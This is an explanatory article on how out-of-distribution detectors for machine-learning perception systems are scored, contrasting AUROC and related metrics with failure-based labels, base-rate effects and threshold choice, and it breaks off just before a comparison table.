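# Judging out-of-distribution detectors in perception systems by the failures they prevent

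## What does an out-of-distribution detector do, and how is it usually scored?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how much an input to a machine-learning model differs from the model's training data, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers attach these detectors to perception models, which turn camera images or other sensor data into a description of the surroundings. A perception model returns an answer for every image, even one that resembles nothing in its training data, and the answer may come with high confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which on average gave its chosen digit a probability of 91 percent. OOD detectors are one kind of runtime monitor, a component that checks a model in operation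 and can reject its output.

### A monitor in a braking system

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe a pedestrian emergency-braking system they built for a driving simulator. When radar predicts that the car will hit an object in less than four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to a neural network trained to find pedestrians. If the network finds one, an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector examines a patch of pixels around the supposed pedestrian. A set of rules then checks that the detection is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in mid-air. The car brakes only if the detection passes these rules and the OOD detector raises no alarm.

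The designers added the detector as a safety monitor to prevent what they call ghost braking, in which the system brakes hard for something like a traffic cone. The driver has almost no chance to counteract this. The other hazard they identified was the system overlooking a pedestrian, but in that case the driver can still brake.

Borg and colleagues tested the system on images that had played no part in its development, 158,066 of them with objects within 80 metres. The detector cut false detections from 330 to 23. About half of the 330 were pyramids, and it rejected every one; most of the others were children whom the network had found but outlined too inaccurately to count as correct. The detector also rejected 2,762 correct detections, which raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. The system still met its designers' accuracy targets. We can call a car's response to the detector's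 alarm its "fallback action". In this system, the fallback action is not to brake. A different car might slow down or hand control to the driver, which would change the consequences of a wrong alarm.

### Alarm scores and thresholds

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) sorts external monitors by whether they use the model's input, its internal features or its output. The common alarm scores include some of each kind.

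The usual baseline, from Hendrycks and Gimpel, uses only the classifier's output. The classifier computes one number per category, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the results by their sum. The score is the highest of these probabilities, and a low score suggests that the input is out of distribution.

Adding ten to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so those probabilities don't reflect the logits' overall size. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) keep that information by computing an energy, −log(exp f₁ + … + exp fₖ), where f₁ to fₖ are the logits. Energy is low when at least one logit is large, so the detector flags inputs with high energy. In their example, a familiar photograph and a picture of a house number had almost the same highest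 softmax probability, 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

Distance scores use features, the numbers a network computes from an image before giving its answer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, average the features of the training images in each category and measure how far a new image's features lie from the nearest average. They use the Mahalanobis distance, (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ), where z is the new image's features, μ the category average and Σ the covariance of the training features. This distance gives less weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary a lot. A nearest-neighbour score, which *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) lists among the more recent approaches, instead uses the distance to the k-th closest training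 example.

The braking system's detector is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and then rebuild it. It tends to rebuild familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so its reconstruction error, the mean squared difference between the original and the copy, can serve as the score.

A detector decides whether to flag an input by comparing its score with a threshold, λ. Let S(x) be the score of input x, with higher values meaning less familiar (the softmax score needs a minus sign to fit this convention). The detector flags x if S(x) ≥ λ and accepts it otherwise. In the braking system λ is 0.004, so a reconstruction error of 0.005 cancels the braking and an error of 0.003 lets it go ahead. Borg and colleagues chose this value so that the detector rejected about as many validation images as there were true outliers among them. Liu and colleagues choose their threshold using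 only familiar images, so that the detector accepts a large share of them. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also rejects more familiar ones. Sometimes no threshold works. At close range the autoencoder could not reliably separate pedestrians from cylinders, so the designers switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

### Three kinds of unfamiliar input

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) identifies three meanings of "out of distribution" in researchers' test sets.

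Under covariate shift, the input looks different but the correct output stays the same. Fog, nightfall and a faulty sensor all have this effect. The model may or may not still recognize a pedestrian in fog, for example.

A novel class is a kind of object for which the model has no category. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a car whose model was trained on a street-scene dataset without dogs. The model cannot label the dog correctly because none of its categories fits.

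Adversarial inputs are images or objects that an attacker has altered to make the model fail with high confidence. The alteration may be invisible to people, or as crude as black lines painted on a road so that a car's software mistakes them for lane markings.

Researchers disagree about which of these a detector should flag. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts a blurred photograph of a dog as in-distribution for a model trained to recognise dogs, on the grounds that the model should still recognise it, so a detector that flags the photograph is marked wrong. *DisCoPatch* (2025) includes corrupted versions of familiar images among the inputs to detect, and would count the same flag as correct.

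Zhang and colleagues also noted that earlier work lacked a formal definition and gave one. A distribution is out-of-distribution relative to the training distribution if some region of possible inputs and labels holds nearly all of its probability and almost none of the training distribution's. Nobody can compute this for real photographs, so researchers use whole datasets in place of the distributions in experiments.

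### The standard test

According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the usual way of scoring a detector goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel, who also coined the term "out-of-distribution detection". They reused existing datasets because good test data for anomalies were scarce.

Suppose the model is a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as aeroplane, bird and truck. The experimenter uses CIFAR-10's test images, which were held out from training, as the in-distribution set. The out-of-distribution set is another dataset with no categories in common, such as SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers. The experimenter mixes the two sets and labels each image with the set it came from. The detector then scores every image and is judged by how well its scores separate the two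 sets.

Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from one "out" dataset because their content overlapped with CIFAR. They also split the "out" datasets into near and far groups. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains pictures of other objects, and the far group contains digits, textures and scenery. For ImageNet, a dataset with a thousand categories, they could not separate the groups by meaning, so they used how well existing detectors performed on each dataset. Low scores on ImageNet's near group are therefore partly a result of how they formed the group.

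Tuning can also make a detector's score misleading. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tuned their detector, ODIN, on 1,000 images held out from each "out" dataset and tested it on the rest of that dataset. A detector on the road can't be tuned this way, because samples of the unfamiliar images it will encounter aren't available beforehand. Zhang and colleagues tune on separate images whose categories do not appear in the test.

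The main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector gives a higher alarm score to a randomly chosen input it should flag than to a randomly chosen input it should accept, with ties counting as half.

| Image | Membership label | Alarm score |
|---|---|---|
| A | in | 0.1 |
| B | in | 0.3 |
| C | in | 0.6 |
| D | out | 0.2 |
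| E | out | 0.7 |
| F | out | 0.9 |

The three "out" images and three "in" images form nine out-in pairs. E and F each score higher than all three "in" images, so six pairs are in the right order. D scores higher than A but lower than B and C, which adds one more. The AUROC is therefore 7/9, or about 78 percent. Random scores would give 50 percent on average, and perfect separation would give 100 percent.

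The curve in the name gives the same figure. It plots the share of "out" images flagged (vertical axis) against the share of "in" images flagged (horizontal axis) as the threshold is lowered. At a threshold of 0.7, the detector flags two thirds of the "out" images and none of the "in" images. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 adds B and C, which are both "in", so the curve stays at a height of two thirds until it is two thirds of the way across. At 0.2 the detector also flags D, which is "out", so the curve rises to the top and stays there. The area under the curve is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1 = 7/9.

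A detector in use has one threshold, so most papers also report an error rate, which is the share of "out" images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 percent of the "in" images. With three "in" images, the nearest equivalent is to accept all of them, which puts the threshold just above 0.6. The detector then also accepts D, so the error rate is one in three.

### Which class is "positive"?

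Papers usually call this second figure "FPR at 95% TPR", the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95 percent, and the name has caused much confusion. Liang and colleagues call "in" images positive, so their false positive is an unfamiliar image that the detector accepted. Zhang and colleagues call "out" images positive, so the phrase, read literally, means the share of familiar images flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95 percent of the unfamiliar ones. On the six images above, catching every "out" image requires a threshold of 0.2, which also flags B and C, so the error rate is two in three instead of one in three.

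Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, pointed out that published figures under the same name are therefore different metrics. For one detector they simulated, the two conventions give 46 percent and 80 percent. Some papers mix the conventions. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, treats "out" images as positive but sets the threshold so that 95 percent of "in" images are classified correctly. AUROC is the same under either convention, because swapping the classes and reversing the scores leaves every pair in the same order.

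A miss is an input that the detector accepted but should have flagged, and a false alarm is one that it flagged but should have accepted. Liang and colleagues report the miss rate when the detector accepts 95 percent of in-distribution inputs. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and cropped TinyImageNet images as the out-of-distribution data, the softmax baseline missed 34.7 percent of the unfamiliar images and ODIN missed 4.3 percent. The baseline missed about a third of them even though its AUROC was 95.3 percent, which sounds close to perfect.

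The two measures can rank detectors differently. On images of textures, Liu and colleagues' energy score had a better miss rate than softmax (52.8 versus 59.3 percent) but a worse AUROC (85.2 versus 88.5). Averaged over six "out" datasets, it lowered the miss rate from 51.0 to 33.0 percent but raised AUROC only from 90.9 to 91.9. Both measures remain in use, for instance in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey, describes pairing one "in" dataset with several "out" datasets as the general practice.

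### What the test leaves out

Hendrycks and Gimpel studied both how to predict whether a classifier's answer is wrong and how to tell whether an image comes from a different distribution. They scored the softmax baseline on each problem separately. For CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 93 percent on the first and 95 percent on the second, with photographs of scenes as the out-of-distribution images. The standard test covers only the second problem. Its labels record where an image came from, so they are the same for any classifier trained on that dataset, however accurate it is. If the classifier misclassifies image B in the table, a familiar image with a score of 0.3, the AUROC is still 7/9 and accepting B still counts as the correct decision, because neither depends on whether the classifier was right.

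## Would a perfect out-of-distribution detector catch the model's mistakes?

A perfect OOD detector would flag every unfamiliar input and accept every familiar one. It would still miss some of the model's mistakes, because models also get familiar inputs wrong. It would reject some correct answers too, because models get many unfamiliar inputs right. There are four possible cases:

| | Model is right | Model is wrong |
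|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Detector accepts a correct output | Detector accepts an error |
| Unfamiliar input | Detector rejects a correct output | Detector rejects an error |

If a car's network misses a pedestrian in ordinary daylight, the detector gives no warning because the scene is familiar. This case belongs in the top right cell. A detector that treats fog as unfamiliar also discards correct detections of pedestrians in fog.

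### The model's scope

Guérin and colleagues argue that a safety monitor should separate the columns of this table, whereas the standard test checks whether it separates the rows. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs that the model gets right:

D_f = {x ∈ X | f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here X is the set of possible inputs, f(x) is the model's output for input x, and Ω(x) is the correct output. "Out-of-model-scope detection" means flagging every input outside D_f and accepting every input inside it. Experimenters score it with failure labels, which record whether the monitored model got each input wrong, instead of the standard test's membership labels. They can evaluate the same detector's alarm scores against either set of labels.

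The scope is specific to each model. A network with different weights makes different mistakes, so its ideal monitor is also different. Later studies of monitors have taken up the distinction, including *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), on choosing thresholds, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on landing aircraft by camera.

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose nearly the same definition and show how much accuracy on the same unfamiliar images depends on the model. They tested several ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-R, a collection of cartoons, graffiti and other renditions of ImageNet's categories. A standard network classified 36.2 percent of these images correctly. A similar network trained with CLIP, a method that uses much more varied images, classified 60.6 percent correctly, and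 a larger CLIP network 87.7 percent. With any of these networks, a perfect detector of unfamiliar styles would reject all of the images, including those the network classified correctly.

Membership labels can make a better model look worse. Averly and Chao set the softmax detector's threshold so that it accepted 95 percent of ordinary ImageNet images. At that threshold, the detector accepted 71.6 percent of the renditions with the standard network, 92.3 percent with the first CLIP network and 96.1 percent with the larger one. If every rendition counts as "out", the larger CLIP network has the worst result, although it classified the renditions best.

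### Where does "in-distribution" end?

Guérin and colleagues also object that nobody can say exactly where the training distribution ends. They brightened CIFAR-10 test photographs in steps and recorded one network's accuracy at each level:

| Brightness level | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0.937 |
| 2 | 0.804 |
| 3 | 0.552 |
| 4 | 0.379 |

At level 2 the photographs look different, but the network still classifies four out of five correctly. Whoever builds a test set has to decide whether "out-of-distribution" starts at level 2, 3 or 4, and the data don't determine the answer. Adversarial inputs raise the same difficulty, because changing a few random pixels may cause a few extra errors without being an attack. Novel classes are clearer, since a dinosaur, for example, fits none of CIFAR-10's ten categories. Even so, a photograph of a dog can be so overexposed that it is unclear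 whether "dog" is still the right label.

Even ordinary test images may not count as in-distribution. Guérin and colleagues cite Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), who found that new images almost never fall within the region spanned by the training examples (their convex hull), so a model has to extrapolate to classify them. On a strict reading, only the training images themselves are in-distribution.

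Researchers disagree about how detectors should treat covariate shift. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) counts shifted images of known categories as "in", while *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some shifts spoil the image for the task, and that a detector should reject those. Averly and Chao point out that counting all shifted images as "in" assumes the model gets them all right, and counting them all as "out" assumes it gets them all wrong. Failure labels require neither assumption, because the experimenter can run the model to see which images it gets wrong.

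Another option is to redefine "out-of-distribution". In the thesis *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2022) considers a model that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from camera images. If its training images show dry runways by day and by night, but wet runways only by day, a wet runway at night is a new combination of familiar features. Valentin asks whether such a combination should count as out-of-distribution even if the model handles it well, and proposes calling an input in-distribution when a correct answer exists, the model's estimates of its own uncertainty are reliable, and differently trained versions of the model give similar answers. Engineers can check the agreement between versions without knowing the correct answer, but Valentin warns that models with a similar structure may agree on a wrong one.

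### A simulated perfect detector

To find out how much the difference matters in practice, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the membership labels as its decisions. They paired each of three image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) with nine "out" sets. Three of these contained novel classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated copies of the test images, and three contained adversarial versions of the test images. They used two networks for each of the 27 pairings, which gave 54 test cases.

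They measured the detector's recall, the share of the model's errors that it flagged, and its precision, the share of flagged inputs that were errors. In the 18 novel-class cases the median recall was below 0.93, so in at least half of them the perfect detector missed more than 7 percent of the errors. It missed a larger share under covariate shift and adversarial attack. Its precision was 1 on novel classes, where every answer is wrong, but was well below 1 on the other kinds of input.

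The brightness figures help explain the poorer results under covariate shift. Suppose a test contains 10,000 original photographs and a copy of each at level 3. The network gets 630 originals and 4,480 copies wrong. A perfect detector flags all the copies, so it catches 4,480 of the 5,110 errors, or 88 percent, and discards 5,520 correct answers. With copies at level 2, it catches 1,960 of 2,590 errors, or 76 percent, and discards 8,040 correct answers. The detector does worse on the milder shift because fewer of the flagged images are errors, while it still misses the 630 errors on originals.

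### How the test mix changes the result

When the "out" inputs all belong to novel classes, a perfect detector's recall depends on only two numbers. One is the classifier's error rate on familiar inputs, e, and the other is the share of novel inputs in the test, p. The detector catches all the errors on novel inputs and none of the errors on familiar ones:

recall = p / (p + (1 − p)e)

Suppose a classifier is right about 95 percent of familiar inputs, so that e is 0.05. In a test with 10,000 familiar and 10,000 novel inputs, it makes 500 errors on the familiar ones and 10,000 on the novel ones. The perfect detector catches 10,000 of 10,500 errors, about 95 percent. The same classifier and detector give very different figures when novel inputs are rarer:

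| Novel inputs among 20,000 | Errors on novel inputs (all caught) | Errors on familiar inputs (all missed) | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10,000 | 500 | 95% |
| 10% | 2,000 | 900 | 69% |
| 1% | 200 | 990 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 999 | 2% |

The recall that Guérin and colleagues measured therefore reflects their choice of test sets as well as the difference between inputs that are unfamiliar and inputs the model gets wrong. Their result shows that a perfect OOD detector misses errors, but an engineer can't use it to estimate what share of errors such a detector would miss on a real road. If novel objects are rare there, the share could be far above 7 percent. The calculation also weights all errors equally. If the 200 errors on novel objects are much more dangerous than the 990 on familiar ones, a detector that catches 17 percent of errors removes more than 17 percent of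 the danger.

### Rankings that change with the labels

No real detector is perfect, so engineers also need to know which available one is best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors on the same 54 cases: the softmax baseline, the energy score, the Mahalanobis distance, Outside-the-Box, and versions of softmax and energy combined with ReAct, a technique that clips unusually large values in the network's last layer. They used a statistical test on each pair of monitors to see whether one was reliably better across the cases, first with membership labels and then failure labels.

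The two sets of labels gave different rankings. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall with failure labels, but not with membership labels. The benefit of adding ReAct was also clearer with failure labels. For monitors that need a threshold, the researchers used the threshold that best balanced precision and recall. An engineer without labelled examples could not find that threshold, so the results for these monitors show how they perform when well tuned.

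Failure labels can also be used when building a monitor, to leave out training images that the network misclassified. Outside-the-Box draws boxes around the features of the training images and flags any input whose features fall outside them. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and the features of such images are often outliers that stretch the boxes. When Guérin and colleagues left the misclassified images out, the monitor's average recall rose from 0.75 to 0.77. Its average precision stayed at 0.68 to two decimal places, though their test detected a slight loss. This step would make little sense for an OOD detector, because misclassified training images are still in-distribution.

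Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) found a larger reversal in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*. They compared softmax with GradNorm, a detector based on the gradients of the network's training loss, using an ImageNet classifier and four "out" datasets. They measured the share of "out" images accepted when the threshold accepts 95 percent of the "in" images. Softmax was 27.54 percentage points worse than GradNorm when all of ImageNet's validation images counted as "in", but 16.55 points better when only the correctly classified ones did.

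This happens because the threshold is set to accept a fixed share of familiar images, including ones the classifier gets wrong. If a classifier gets 2,000 of 10,000 familiar images wrong, a detector that must accept 9,500 of the 10,000 has to accept at least 1,500 of those errors, however well it can recognise them. Softmax usually gives misclassified images a low score, so it can accept them only with a lenient threshold, which also lets in many novel images. When the detector no longer has to accept the errors, the threshold can be stricter. Averly and Chao made the same change with a ResNet-50 classifier and eight novel-class datasets. All five of their detectors accepted fewer novel images, and softmax improved most and ended up level with the newer methods.

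This comparison only excludes the misclassified images, whereas Zhu and colleagues' full "human-centric" evaluation counts them as inputs to reject. It sets the threshold using correctly classified training images, then measures how often the detector rejects a correct output or accepts an error. Zhu and colleagues applied it to nine detectors, 45 classifiers and eight test datasets, including corrupted and stylised images as well as novel classes. No detector consistently beat softmax by a significant margin.

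The results also varied greatly between classifiers. ViM, a detector that combines features with logits, made wrong decisions 36.5 percentage points more often than softmax on VGG19, an older network. On the newer Swin-B, ViM was the best detector and beat softmax by 0.14 points. These figures are averages over the eight datasets, four of which contain only novel classes, so they also depend on the mix of datasets.

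Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, examined how a detector can improve on one set of labels and get worse on the other. They collected 31,807 images from 637 categories absent from the standard ImageNet classifier's training data, choosing images that otherwise resembled ImageNet's own. They then computed each detector's AUROC, averaged over 13 networks, once with membership labels and once with failure labels. We call the second figure "failure AUROC".

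| Detector | AUROC, membership labels | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 79.8 | 86.9 |
| Largest logit | 80.5 | 84.1 |
| Energy | 79.9 | 83.1 |
| ReAct | 63.4 | 65.7 |

Using the largest logit instead of the highest softmax probability improves a detector's result by 0.7 points on membership labels and lowers it by 2.8 points on failure labels. Yang and colleagues found that the two scores ranked the novel images almost identically. The difference came from familiar images that the classifier got wrong, which the largest logit ranked as more familiar than softmax did. This improves the result on membership labels, but a monitor that does this lets more errors through.

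Yang and colleagues report that earlier work with failure labels, including the FD-Shifts benchmark, also found no gain from newer detectors. ReAct, however, helped in Guérin and colleagues' tests on small images, though it does far worse than plain energy in the table above. A detector's rank on one set of models and images is therefore weak evidence about its rank on another, even when both tests use failure labels.

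### When is membership a useful substitute?

Labeling a model's failures requires the correct answer for every input, familiar or shifted. In laboratory tests these answers are usually available because standard datasets include them, so the experimenter only has to run the model. In operation the answers may arrive years later or never, and engineers may be able to observe only a change in the inputs. They could then use distribution membership as a substitute for failure labels, provided that the model tends to do worse on unfamiliar inputs.

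In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on models that use CT scans to predict how long cancer patients will survive or remain free of a recurrence. They used records of 2,366 patients with head and neck cancer. For each of four scanner settings, such as slice thickness, and each of four outcomes, they trained a model on scans from one range of the setting and tested it on scans from another. Here, the models did generally predict less accurately on the unfamiliar scans, but several detectors designed for classifiers failed to recognise those scans. The energy score had an average AUROC of 41 percent, which is worse than guessing, because it tended to rate the familiar scans as more unusual. Each test set held only 100 scans, so these are rough estimates.

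Unfamiliar inputs do not always lead to worse results. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports tests of a model on tissue images from two outside sites. The model's performance dropped sharply at one site and held steady or improved slightly at the other. The study concludes that detecting a shift in the inputs can give an early warning but can't show whether the shift does harm. The model's confidence was more informative because it fell only at the site where performance fell.

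For some purposes, it may be enough to detect that conditions have changed, whether or not the model has failed yet. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes monitoring for sudden changes, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse where a robot works, and slow ones, such as plants growing around a farm robot. An alarm can prompt engineers to retrain the model and review the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe to use. Guérin and colleagues accept a related use, in which one could define a set of images as out-of-distribution when the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit, and track this over time. This definition applies only to whole sets, so a car can't use it to check whether to trust a single image.

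Membership labels are easier to defend where novel objects are the main concern. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, describes the inputs to detect as those to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". A classifier that must choose one of its known categories gets every novel object wrong, so the two kinds of label match on novel objects. Yang and colleagues add that finding new categories is also useful for collecting data and for systems that go on learning. For other perception models, the two kinds of label can differ. A pedestrian detector that ignores a traffic cone gives the right output, even if the cone is new to it.

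This defence concerns what a detector ought to flag, and real detectors often fail to flag novel objects. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the usual scores measure something other than membership. Softmax and energy measure how unsure the classifier is among known categories, and feature distances measure whether the network represents an input unusually. A novel object may neither make the classifier unsure nor produce unusual features. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so their features overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance achieved an AUROC of only 53.7 percent. Across 14 ImageNet models, logit-based scores accepted an average of more than 60 percent of "out" images when the threshold accepted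 95 percent of familiar ones.

If the network confidently calls a dog a cat, the detector misses the error under either kind of label, so changing the labels won't help. Averly and Chao found that softmax was the best of their five detectors at catching errors on familiar images, while the best detector for novel classes varied with the classifier. They suggest combining softmax with another detector to cover both cases.

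## What can a high AUROC hide?

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms if the inputs it should flag are rare. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare they are, because it measures how often the detector scores a random input it should flag above a random input it should accept. Failure AUROC has the same limitation, so better labels don't solve the problem.

### Rare events

Suppose a detector checks ten frames a second from a car's camera. It misses 5 percent of the frames it should flag and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the others. To find its AUROC, we need to make an assumption about its scores, and the simplest is that they are normally distributed in each group of frames, with the same standard deviation.

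The threshold then lies 1.645 standard deviations above the average score of the frames to accept, because 5 percent of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. It lies equally far below the average score of the frames to flag, so the two averages are 3.29 standard deviations apart. If we draw one frame from each group, the difference between their scores is also normal, with a mean of 3.29 and a standard deviation of √2. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

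AUROC = Φ(3.29 / √2) = Φ(2.33) ≈ 0.99

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

Now suppose that one frame in 1,000 deserves an alarm. An hour of driving has 36,000 frames, of which 36 deserve one, and the detector catches about 34 of them. It also flags 5 percent of the other 35,964, which is about 1,800 false alarms. Only 34 of some 1,830 alarms are right, or 1.9 percent. In general, if π is the share of frames that deserve an alarm, r the share of those that the detector catches and a its false-alarm rate, then

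share of alarms that are right = πr / (πr + (1 − π)a)

The same detector looks very different as π changes:

| Frames that deserve an alarm | Right alarms per hour | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17,100 | 900 | 95% |
| 10% | 3,420 | 1,620 | 68% |
| 1% | 342 | 1,782 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 34 | 1,798 | 1.9% |

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more of the frames it should flag. In the last row, for half of the alarms to be correct, the threshold has to be so high that the detector misses half of those frames. It then raises about 18 correct alarms and 18 false ones an hour.

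False alarms on several frames may cause only one interruption, or none. Consecutive frames look alike, so false alarms may come in runs, and a system can wait for several alarms in a row before it acts. It can also use the detector only when a collision looks likely, as Borg and colleagues' braking system does. This changes both the number of frames the detector checks and the share of them that should raise an alarm.

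*Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024), on finding damage in structures from images, discusses the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how rare the inputs to be caught are. Test sets encourage this mistake because they contain so many of those inputs. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), which concerns AI agents rather than perception, 144 of 165 test runs were failures, and 97 to 99 percent of the monitor's flags were correct. The study warns that most flags would be false alarms at realistic failure rates.

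Some papers also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which, unlike AUROC, depends on how rare out-of-distribution images are. *OpenMIBOOD* computes it twice, first with in-distribution images as the positive class and then with out-of-distribution images, and combines the results. But this measure depends on the mix of images in the test set, which may be very different from the mix in actual use.

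In *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, Rashidi (2026) converted AUROC into alarms per hour for surveillance cameras. The deliberately simple detectors measured how far each frame's features lay from those of normal footage. Their average AUROC was 70 percent when tested on the same camera that supplied the normal footage. With thresholds that caught 90 percent of the unusual frames, they raised about 26,400 false alarms an hour at ten frames a second. An AUROC of 70 percent isn't high, so this is weak evidence about the best detectors, but it shows that a detector with a middling score may be of little use to someone watching the screens.

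### Averaging over thresholds

The AUROC is the average share of out-of-distribution inputs that a detector catches as its false-alarm rate goes from 0 to 100 percent. If a car can tolerate false alarms on at most 1 percent of frames, or about 360 an hour at 10 frames per second, only the first hundredth of the curve matters. That part contributes at most 0.01 to the AUROC, and the rest comes from thresholds that would cause too many false alarms to use in the car.

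*RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors that read a humanoid robot's body sensors, not its cameras. The researchers introduced 15 kinds of fault in simulations of four tasks, including walking and throwing. They measured each monitor's AUROC and the share of faulty episodes it caught when its threshold allowed a false alarm in only 0.5 percent of normal episodes. Each monitor also had a simple check for sensor values outside the normal range.

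| Monitor | Average AUROC | Faulty episodes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 0.67 | 34% |
| Isolation Forest | 0.69 | 34% |
| PatchAD | 0.73 | 16% |
| LSTM-VAE | 0.77 | 38% |
| RAPT | 0.92 | 72% |

RAPT's AUROC is about a fifth higher than that of LSTM-VAE, the next best, but RAPT catches nearly twice as many faults. PatchAD has a higher AUROC than Isolation Forest but catches less than half as many faults. This gap depends on the range check, without which both catch 18 percent. Munn and colleagues attribute the wider differences in faults caught to overlap between the extreme scores of normal and faulty episodes, which matters most when false alarms must be rare.

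A single threshold can also produce very different false-alarm rates for different objects in an image. In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) studied networks that draw a box around each object they find. They set one threshold so that about 5 percent of familiar objects in street scenes would cause a false alarm. When they grouped the boxes by size and by whether they touched the edge of the image, the false-alarm rate ranged from almost zero to 36.6 percent across groups, even though the AUROC was 94.4 percent. The excess false alarms came from small boxes and boxes at the edge, which in a street scene can be distant objects and ones just entering the view.

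Their remedy is to compare each box's score only with those of familiar boxes in the same group. In their simple example, familiar small objects have an average distance score of 10 and familiar large ones 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. Unfamiliar objects of either size score 2 higher. A large unfamiliar object therefore scores about 2, far below a familiar small one, so a single threshold for all boxes misses it. Using a separate scale for each size raises the AUROC from 71 to 92 percent. On the street scenes, the full method narrowed the range of false-alarm rates to 2.6 to 5.8 percent.

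### Choosing a threshold in advance

AUROC does not show where to set the threshold, and the test can make that choice look easier than it is. If an experimenter sets the threshold to catch 95 percent of the "out" images, the threshold changes with each "out" dataset, but a detector in use has to keep the same one.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues showed how much the choice of threshold matters for ODIN on a CIFAR-10 classifier. With a threshold tailored to photographs of house numbers, ODIN would miss 18.5 percent of them and flag 18.5 percent of familiar images. With a threshold that flagged 5 percent of familiar images, it missed 50.9 percent of the house numbers but only 4.3 percent of the TinyImageNet pictures.

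Some researchers argue that a good detector should leave a wide gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images, so that a badly placed threshold does little harm. AUROC doesn't measure the size of this gap because it depends only on the order of the scores. A detector that gives every familiar image 0.49 and every unfamiliar one 0.51 has a perfect AUROC.

Their alternative is the area under the threshold curve, or AUTC. It requires scores between 0 and 1. For every threshold in that range, one computes the share of familiar images flagged and the share of unfamiliar images accepted, and plots both against the threshold. AUTC is the average of the two areas:

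AUTC = (AUFPR + AUFNR) / 2

AUFPR is the area under the curve of false alarms, and AUFNR is the area under the curve of misses. Lower is better. Both are 0 when all familiar images score 0 and all unfamiliar ones score 1, and a random detector gets 0.5.

The first area equals the average score of the familiar images, and the second equals one minus the average score of the unfamiliar ones. For the six images in the earlier AUROC example, the "in" scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 average 0.33, and the "out" scores of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9 average 0.60, so the AUTC is (0.33 + 0.40) / 2, or about 0.37.

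One weakness of AUTC is that it changes with the scale of the scores. If we halve all six scores and the threshold, the detector makes the same decisions and its AUROC is still 7/9, but its AUTC rises to 0.43. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity. They also note that AUTC weights misses and false alarms equally and discourages scores that express a realistic probability, since it rewards only zeros and ones. Because AUTC depends only on two averages, it can't show how a detector behaves when false alarms must be very rare. That behavior depends on the few familiar inputs with the highest scores.

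Their comparison of ODIN with SNGP, a network designed to preserve distances between inputs, shows that the measure is useful but limited. The last column gives the share of "out" images the detector misses when it flags 5 percent of familiar ones.

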